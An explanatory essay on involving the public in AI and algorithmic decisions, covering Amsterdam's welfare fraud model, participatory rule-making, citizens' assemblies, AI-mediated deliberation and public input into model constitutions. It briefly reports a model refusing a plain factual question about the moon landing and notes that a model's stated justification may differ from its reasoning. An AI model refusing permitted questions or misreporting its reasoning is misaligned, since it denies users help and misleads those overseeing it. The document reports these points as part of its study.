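In Amsterdam, affected people advised the city not to use Smart Check at all, a system it had been developing since 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by several news organisations, describes the case. The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations, and its final version used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city deliberately chose a type of model whose scores people can understand fairly easily.

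In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It considered the use of applicants' personal data disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes the city's account, the council also objected to the use of birth year and to the lack of democratic control. A clearer explanation of the model's scores would not have answered these objections.

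The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because there was "too much emotion in that group". The council may well have been impossible to persuade, but if the city would accept only approval or suggestions for improvement, it had already decided the most important question, which was whether to go ahead with the project.

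In May 2022, Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged about 53 of every 100 applicants without Dutch nationality, including 18 who did not need investigating. It flagged about 35 of every 100 Dutch applicants, including 14 wrongly. By this count, the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. But about 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% for the others, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was less reliable.

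The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. That aim is reasonable, but statistics can't show that it is the right one. Lighthouse Reports explains that if one group has more applications that need investigating, narrowing one gap between groups widens another. The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which removed most of the difference by nationality but made the model worse for full-time parents relative to other applicants. Benefit recipients could have helped decide whom to protect, but by then the Participation Council had stopped cooperating with the project.

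The city then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. City councillors learned of it only in March, the month officials planned to start. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. It also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

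According to the more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, although the city could not tell whether the model discriminated. The journalists' version is more convincing because they published detailed totals, but they had to trust the city to calculate those totals correctly, since privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

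In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The Participation Council's advice probably didn't decide the result, though the two matched. The city had continued the project for 20 months after receiving the advice, and Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had also called for an end to the project. The council's work more clearly led to the removal of variables. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since the council could improve the model but not stop it. The city has since discontinued the council.

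When the city stopped Smart Check, welfare applicants went back to an unfair process. The city's own comparison had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view. Critics of an algorithm, like its supporters, should still have to compare it with what would replace it.

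Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the burden of reporting every change in their circumstances. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Both points concerned the system's purpose, which the city had settled about two years before it first met the council.

### Building the rule together

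The Participation Council could only comment on a model that the city had designed. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, researchers let the people involved in a food charity help write the rule for distributing donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes their work with 412 Food Rescue, whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

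Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in poverty rate, travel time, time since the last donation and other factors. A program learned each person's priorities from 40 to 50 of these choices. Most participants also wrote their own scoring rule, saw where it disagreed with the learned one, and picked whichever represented them better. Ten chose the learned rule and five chose their own. One man kept his own rule even though it predicted his choices less well (76% against 90%), because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

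For each donation, everyone's model ranks the possible recipients and awards them points. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, against two for A and one for C. A staff member sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the combined rule in a simulation using 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least under the staff's choices got about 5% of the donations, and would have got about 20% under the new rule. The food would also have gone to somewhat poorer areas, and the typical trip would have been 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. The simulation could not show whether volunteers would accept the new trips, but it did show that people without programming experience can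 make a rule that does well on measures that matter to them.

Most participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the charity's staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three staff members took part, compared with eight representatives of recipient organisations, so each staff member had about five times the influence of each representative. The staff did know the whole operation and had to make the rule work, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

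The people who eat the food had no vote, though they had the most at stake. Lee's team explained that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. This is understandable for a first trial. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers attributed this to relying on volunteers and planned to correct it by recruiting from minorities.

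Participants received $10 an hour, and only 15 of the original 23 completed all the individual sessions. Sloane and colleagues argue that organisations should recognise participation as work, because participants improve a system that someone else owns. Low pay also affects who can take part, because someone with two jobs is less likely to attend several sessions over a year. The group may therefore lose the people whose circumstances its other members know least about.

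WeBuildAI also avoided much of the opacity problem because it used about eight facts that everyone could understand, and the participants had helped make the rule. The researchers acknowledge that models with hundreds of inputs would need new techniques. People could not build a language model this way, but they could still decide what an office may use one for.

### Assemblies in 2025 and 2026

Citizens' assemblies on AI usually consider general policy rather than a single system. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 people chosen at random. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. The organisers drew the 40 members from those 177.

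So even a random invitation relies on the 2.5% or so who volunteer. These volunteers were more likely than other survey respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers adjusted the draw to correct for this, and 37.5% of the members had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers. But people willing to give up two weekends to discuss AI may also differ from their neighbours in ways that no survey records, and the organisers could not correct for those.

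The members agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by people, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also asked for limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves.

One proposal called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. An EPFL professor had given the main introduction to AI, and the university's AI centre had organised and partly funded the event. These ties don't prove that EPFL steered the members, who rated its neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But it's hard to notice what an expert has left out, so a high rating is weak evidence that the information was balanced. An independent body could have chosen the speakers.

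It is also unclear what will come of the proposals. The EPFL AI Center calls them a basis for academic, institutional and political reflection, and its report names no authority that promised to adopt or even answer them. The members may still influence politicians, two of whom spoke to them on the first day, but nobody has to explain a decision to ignore the proposals.

Irish politicians have had trouble getting a citizens' assembly on AI started. A parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025, among 85 recommendations listed in SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in June 2026. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, still urging the government to act. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly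 key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent citizens' assembly. The report came from a meeting of stakeholders rather than citizens chosen by lot.

Legislators could require participation, but they may decide against it. Urrutia-Oñate writes in *Who Decides When AI Decides* that an early draft of the EU's AI Act would have required deployers to involve affected communities in their impact assessments, and that the final text dropped this duty. Organisations that consult people voluntarily can choose the topic, the timing and the participants. Abeba Birhane and colleagues have warned that powerful institutions can co-opt participation, and control over these choices makes that easy.

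### Does opacity make deliberation pointless?

Buhmann and Fieseler argue in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy* that opacity makes public deliberation more necessary. Developers can't foresee everything a learned system will do, and they know little about how its effects will conflict with what different people want. People who use the system or live with its results have some of this missing knowledge. A company that can't fully explain its system can't show that it is acceptable just by pointing to its compliance with the law.

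Buhmann and Fieseler recognise that opacity undermines the conditions for good deliberation. Everyone who may suffer harm should be able to take part, but a single meeting is not enough if the system keeps changing. Participants should understand the problem and the proposed solutions, but experts know far more than citizens, and companies can overwhelm people with disclosures. Everyone should be able to raise concerns and change their mind, but experts tend to dominate technical forums. Buhmann and Fieseler propose spreading deliberation across several venues, so that experts and citizens can each contribute what they know.

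Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, doubt that there is a single public to consult. They give the example of COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. A court may care most about overall accuracy, while a defendant may care more about how often the tool wrongly labels people dangerous. Shen's team would bring such groups together to expose the conflict and hear each other's reasons, even if they never agree. WeBuildAI instead added up separate preferences, which lets people vote without responding to one another. Its participants did see how other groups' priorities differed, though, and some staff learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed.

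Panels' dependence on experts is a serious objection when people disagree about facts. A panel that received only the city's summary of the Smart Check pilot would have believed that the model beat the old method. Discussing the summary more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Members would have needed the figures and someone independent to interpret them.

The objection is weaker when the system is opaque to everyone, because experts must also judge it largely by its results. Experts are better at designing tests, but they can report the test results in terms a panel can use, such as how many people out of 1,000 the system would investigate for no good reason. The panel could choose its own adviser and ask for further tests before it decides. De Zwart showed how useful such an adviser can be when he warned that correcting one bias could leave others in place, a problem that later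 results confirmed.

Technical advice also can't replace the panel's judgement. Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte, and all three approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council questioned whether 3% fraud justified the project.

### What would show that participation mattered?

Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they changed anything. The Swiss members rated their final report 10.4 out of 11 before any politician had acted on it. In Pittsburgh, participants came to trust the algorithm and the charity more, but polite listening alone can have that effect.

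To get better evidence of the public's influence, the organisation should write down before the first meeting what it intends to do, which decisions are still open and who will make them. Afterwards it should answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons for any it rejects. If the final decision differs from the plan in a way that participants recommended, and nothing else explains the difference, they probably influenced the decision. Amsterdam's removal of age from the model comes close to meeting this test, but its decision to stop does not, because the pilot's poor results are a better explanation.

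When people's views enter a formula, as in WeBuildAI, researchers can measure the influence of those views directly. They could remove the recipient organisations' votes, run the 1,760 donations through the formula again and count how many would go elsewhere. If hardly any would, those organisations' 24% of the vote made little difference to who got the food.

The strongest sign that people have a real say is that their refusal has consequences. A city could agree in advance that if its panel advises against a system, officials may not test it on real applicants unless elected councillors vote in public to overrule the panel. Under that rule, Amsterdam's councillors would have debated Smart Check before the pilot began, instead of learning about it in the month it was due to start.

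## Can AI help the public deliberate about AI?

A city that wants more than a small panel's view of its fraud model could invite every resident to comment. If a thousand people reply, officials may ask a language model to summarise the comments, and councillors may read only the summary. According to *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* (Mariani, Sacco and colleagues, 2026), AI increasingly affects how governments organise and interpret what the public tells them. But nobody can trace how the model produced the summary, which might leave out a complaint or invent an opinion. Councillors would then be relying on that summary to hold the city to account for the fraud model's results, which also can't be traced.

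People can at least compare this kind of result with its source. An official could read a thousand comments of 65 words each in a day, but a hundred thousand would take about three months.

### Finding agreement by counting votes

The online platform Polis can organise public opinion without a language model. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The software puts people who vote alike into groups, then looks for statements that every group supports. Suppose six residents vote on four statements about the fraud model:

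| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eva | Femi | All who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model to select claims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 67% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Tell people a model selected them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 83% | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| Keep paying people during a review | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 67% | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Random checks are fairer than a model | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 33% | 0 × 1 = 0 |

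Eva and Femi vote identically, and neither matches any of the others on more than two statements, so the software puts them in a group of their own. It scores each statement by multiplying the share of the first group that agrees by the share of the second, so the larger group can't win just by outvoting the smaller one. Four of the six residents want the model and four want payments to continue, but only continuing payments has support in both groups.

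Anyone who has the votes can repeat this calculation, but the result depends on how many groups the software makes. A statement that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. The votes also don't record people's reasons. Femi and Carl may both want payments to continue, Femi because he once fell behind on his rent and Carl because he thinks stopping and restarting them wastes money.

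### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine works with people's reasons as well as their positions. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

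1. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model uses each person's paragraph to predict how she would rank the drafts.
4. The system counts these predictions like votes in a ranked-choice election. It shows the group several of the best drafts, and the members rank them for real.
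5. Members criticise the winning statement in private. The system then writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Groups chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no chance to revise theirs after criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but there was no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised opinions or whether they included the minority's view. Those two qualities matter most if the statement is going to a council.

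Criticism improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked a text they had worked on, the researchers also tested revisions that ignored the criticism, and groups ranked these lower.

Members' views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, while people who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. Groups seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the convergence than the AI does.

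On average, 29% of members held the minority view. It received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the researchers calculated these weights with another machine-learning model, whose estimates of people's opinions had a correlation of 0.64 with the positions those people reported. So the evidence that one opaque model was fair depends partly on a second opaque model.

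The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused such shifts, though earlier sections described how persuasive language models can be. The assembly had no expert testimony, so the shift doesn't show that people became better informed.

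### Later tests and objections

Later results have been mixed. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the method with a small open model, using 1 to 50 drafts. More drafts brought no clear improvement, and a simpler way of choosing among them always scored better. This is only weak evidence against the original method, because language models, not participants, did the scoring.

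In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants clearly preferred having one.

Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not want deliberation to aim at consensus. It also cites other critics' complaint that people can't see whose views shaped which phrase. Tessler's team replies that people can endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly. That is a reasonable answer if the statement does record it fairly, but everyone might approve "residents want the fraud model to be fair" even though it leaves out that half of them want no model.

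Using AI may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Using AI to run a consultation about the city's own AI system could therefore put off many of the system's likely critics.

### Summarising hundreds of opinions

The Habermas Machine experiments used groups of at most five, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on much larger sets of opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had another 4,500 people judge summaries of them. They then trained a small model on these judgements and used it to score further summaries.

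All the models tested were worse at representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes life. These gaps are small, and newer models may do better.

The study also tested whether language models can judge such summaries. Their ratings correlated with people's at less than 0.4, and the specially trained model reached only about 0.48. A city therefore shouldn't rely on one chatbot to approve another's summary.

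*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes leaving people out of a summary from misstating what they said. An official can find a misstatement by comparing a sentence in the summary with the comments it describes, but to find an omission, she has to start from the comments and look for each one in the summary.

### Checking a summary without tracing it

Asking participants to approve the summary is the simplest safeguard, but it is a poor test of a system trained to win approval, because a bland statement may do well. It would be better to ask each person whether the summary includes her view and states it correctly. The city should report the answers separately for each group, since 90 of 100 people could say yes while the 10 who say no are all benefit claimants.

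*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests also showing people the rankings the machine predicted for them, so they can correct mistakes. Zaghouani proposes letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them and veto the final text. The system would also link each clause to the comments behind it, and test the link by removing a comment and rewriting the clause. The wording could also change by chance, so the test would need several runs with and without the comment. Zaghouani offers this as a plan for others to test.

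Publishing the original comments lets outsiders check the summary against them. Suppose the summary says that few residents want payments to continue during a review, but a journalist reads 100 random comments and finds that 30 ask for this. The share among all the comments is probably between 21% and 39%, so "few" is wrong, whatever led the model to write it. Claimants' comments may mention illnesses or debts, so the city should first remove identifying details or let only an independent auditor read the originals.

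An experienced facilitator could also summarise the same comments without seeing the AI's version. Participants would say which summary leaves out their view, without knowing who wrote which. The mediators in the Habermas Machine experiment were not professionals, so a city can't judge from that experiment whether to replace its own facilitators with AI.

Running a model several times independently on the same comments can show whether a finding is stable. If a recommendation appears in only one of three summaries, councillors should not rely on it. But a model that overlooks a minority may do so every time, so the city should also try another company's model. Models trained on similar data may still overlook the same minority.

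Tessler and colleagues (2026) also suggest a way to make very large consultations easier to inspect. A thousand people would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table, then combine the statements ten at a time until one remained. Nobody checking a statement would have to compare it with more than ten texts. However, a view held by one person at every table could disappear in the first round, even though 100 people hold it. Organisers could reduce this risk by passing unresolved objections on with each statement.

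### Can a model stand in for a resident?

Asking language models to play the residents could save a city even more time, but simulated groups can misrepresent real ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared artificial groups with 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each artificial participant started with the answer a real participant had given before the discussion.

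Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao defined it. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the artificial participants almost always did. Even in a comparison that adjusted for participation, the artificial groups reached consensus more often, by 34 percentage points for models in chat mode and 44 for models in reasoning mode. Agreement in an artificial group did not indicate whether the group was right.

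The size of the gap could be different in politics, because a dispute about benefits, unlike a logic puzzle, may not have a correct answer. But Henselmans and colleagues cite a finding by Flechtner (2026) that simulations also fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. The Habermas Machine simulates votes too, but real members then rank the statements and can reject its prediction.

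*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system between these two approaches. Each user has an AI representative that deliberates for her, and she can edit its contributions or withdraw. This addresses the problem that few people have time to keep returning to a long discussion. But she has to read what her representative wrote to correct it, which takes some of the time it was meant to save.

Simulations could help a city draft questions or anticipate objections, but they can't replace a claimant who knows that the office's letters arrive after the deadline to reply.

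### Letting the public write a model's rules

AI has helped process public input, which can also shape the AI itself. In *Constitutional AI*, a model compares possible responses using a list of written principles, called a constitution, and is then trained to favour the better ones. One such principle is to prefer the more respectful response. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a civic organisation, used a version of Polis to ask the American public for principles.

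The 1,002 participants reflected the adult population in age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275. They then kept the statements with the most support across two opinion groups until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. Each statement's score was its level of support in one group multiplied by its level of support in the other, and the lowest score they accepted was about 0.72. Because neither level can exceed 1, an estimated 72% or more of each group agreed with every statement they kept.

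*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is largely accurate. Although the larger group could not outvote the smaller one, people too few to form their own group could still be outvoted.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer.

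The public's influence had limits. Selecting statements with broad support left out the contested ones, and participants did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict. The model had to make the trade-off when, for example, helping a user could harm someone else.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and deferred or rejected others.

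OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into new rules. In one, a model proposed and tested changes. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted the proposals. The researcher noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. OpenAI published its data and acknowledged that a largely automated process may lack legitimacy. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

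Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, lists Anthropic staff, several Claude models and many other contributors as its authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic still decides what Claude should value, and that such a thorough document makes open questions look settled. The first objection is correct. The second is less convincing, because a detailed rule also gives critics something definite to dispute. The legal website Lawfare raises the question of whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have real authority to change it.

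Civic and academic groups have also tried to involve the public. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, review ten teams that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design procedures for public input. They find that the teams shared assumptions they rarely stated, and suggest that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry. Mariani and colleagues examine four European projects that apply AI to democratic participation, but report that widely adopted examples remain scarce or poorly documented. The exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic were consultations, in Arnstein's terms, because the companies kept the final decision.

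### Did the rule produce the answer?

Someone who helped write a rule for an AI model may want to know whether it produced the answer she received, but at present nobody can reliably tell her. The rules mostly influence a model through training, which leaves no record of the rule behind each answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons.

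Huang's team had no direct measure of how closely its model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow specific principles. OpenAI has since published tests that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. These tests can measure how often a model complies, but they can't explain why it does or doesn't.

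A developer could learn more by training one model with a rule and an otherwise identical model without it, then asking both the same question many times. If the model trained with the rule usually gave balanced answers and the other did not, the rule would probably be the reason. But few outsiders could afford this, and it would show how the rule tends to affect answers, not what caused a particular one. Asking the model which rule it followed doesn't reliably identify the cause either, because the justification it gives may differ from its reasoning.

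It is easier to show that an answer breaks a rule. If the constitution requires balanced information, and a claimant asks the model about a dispute with the benefits office, the model should not give only the office's side. If it does, she can compare the answer with the rule and complain without knowing what went wrong inside the model. Her complaint will achieve little unless someone at the company has a duty to answer it.
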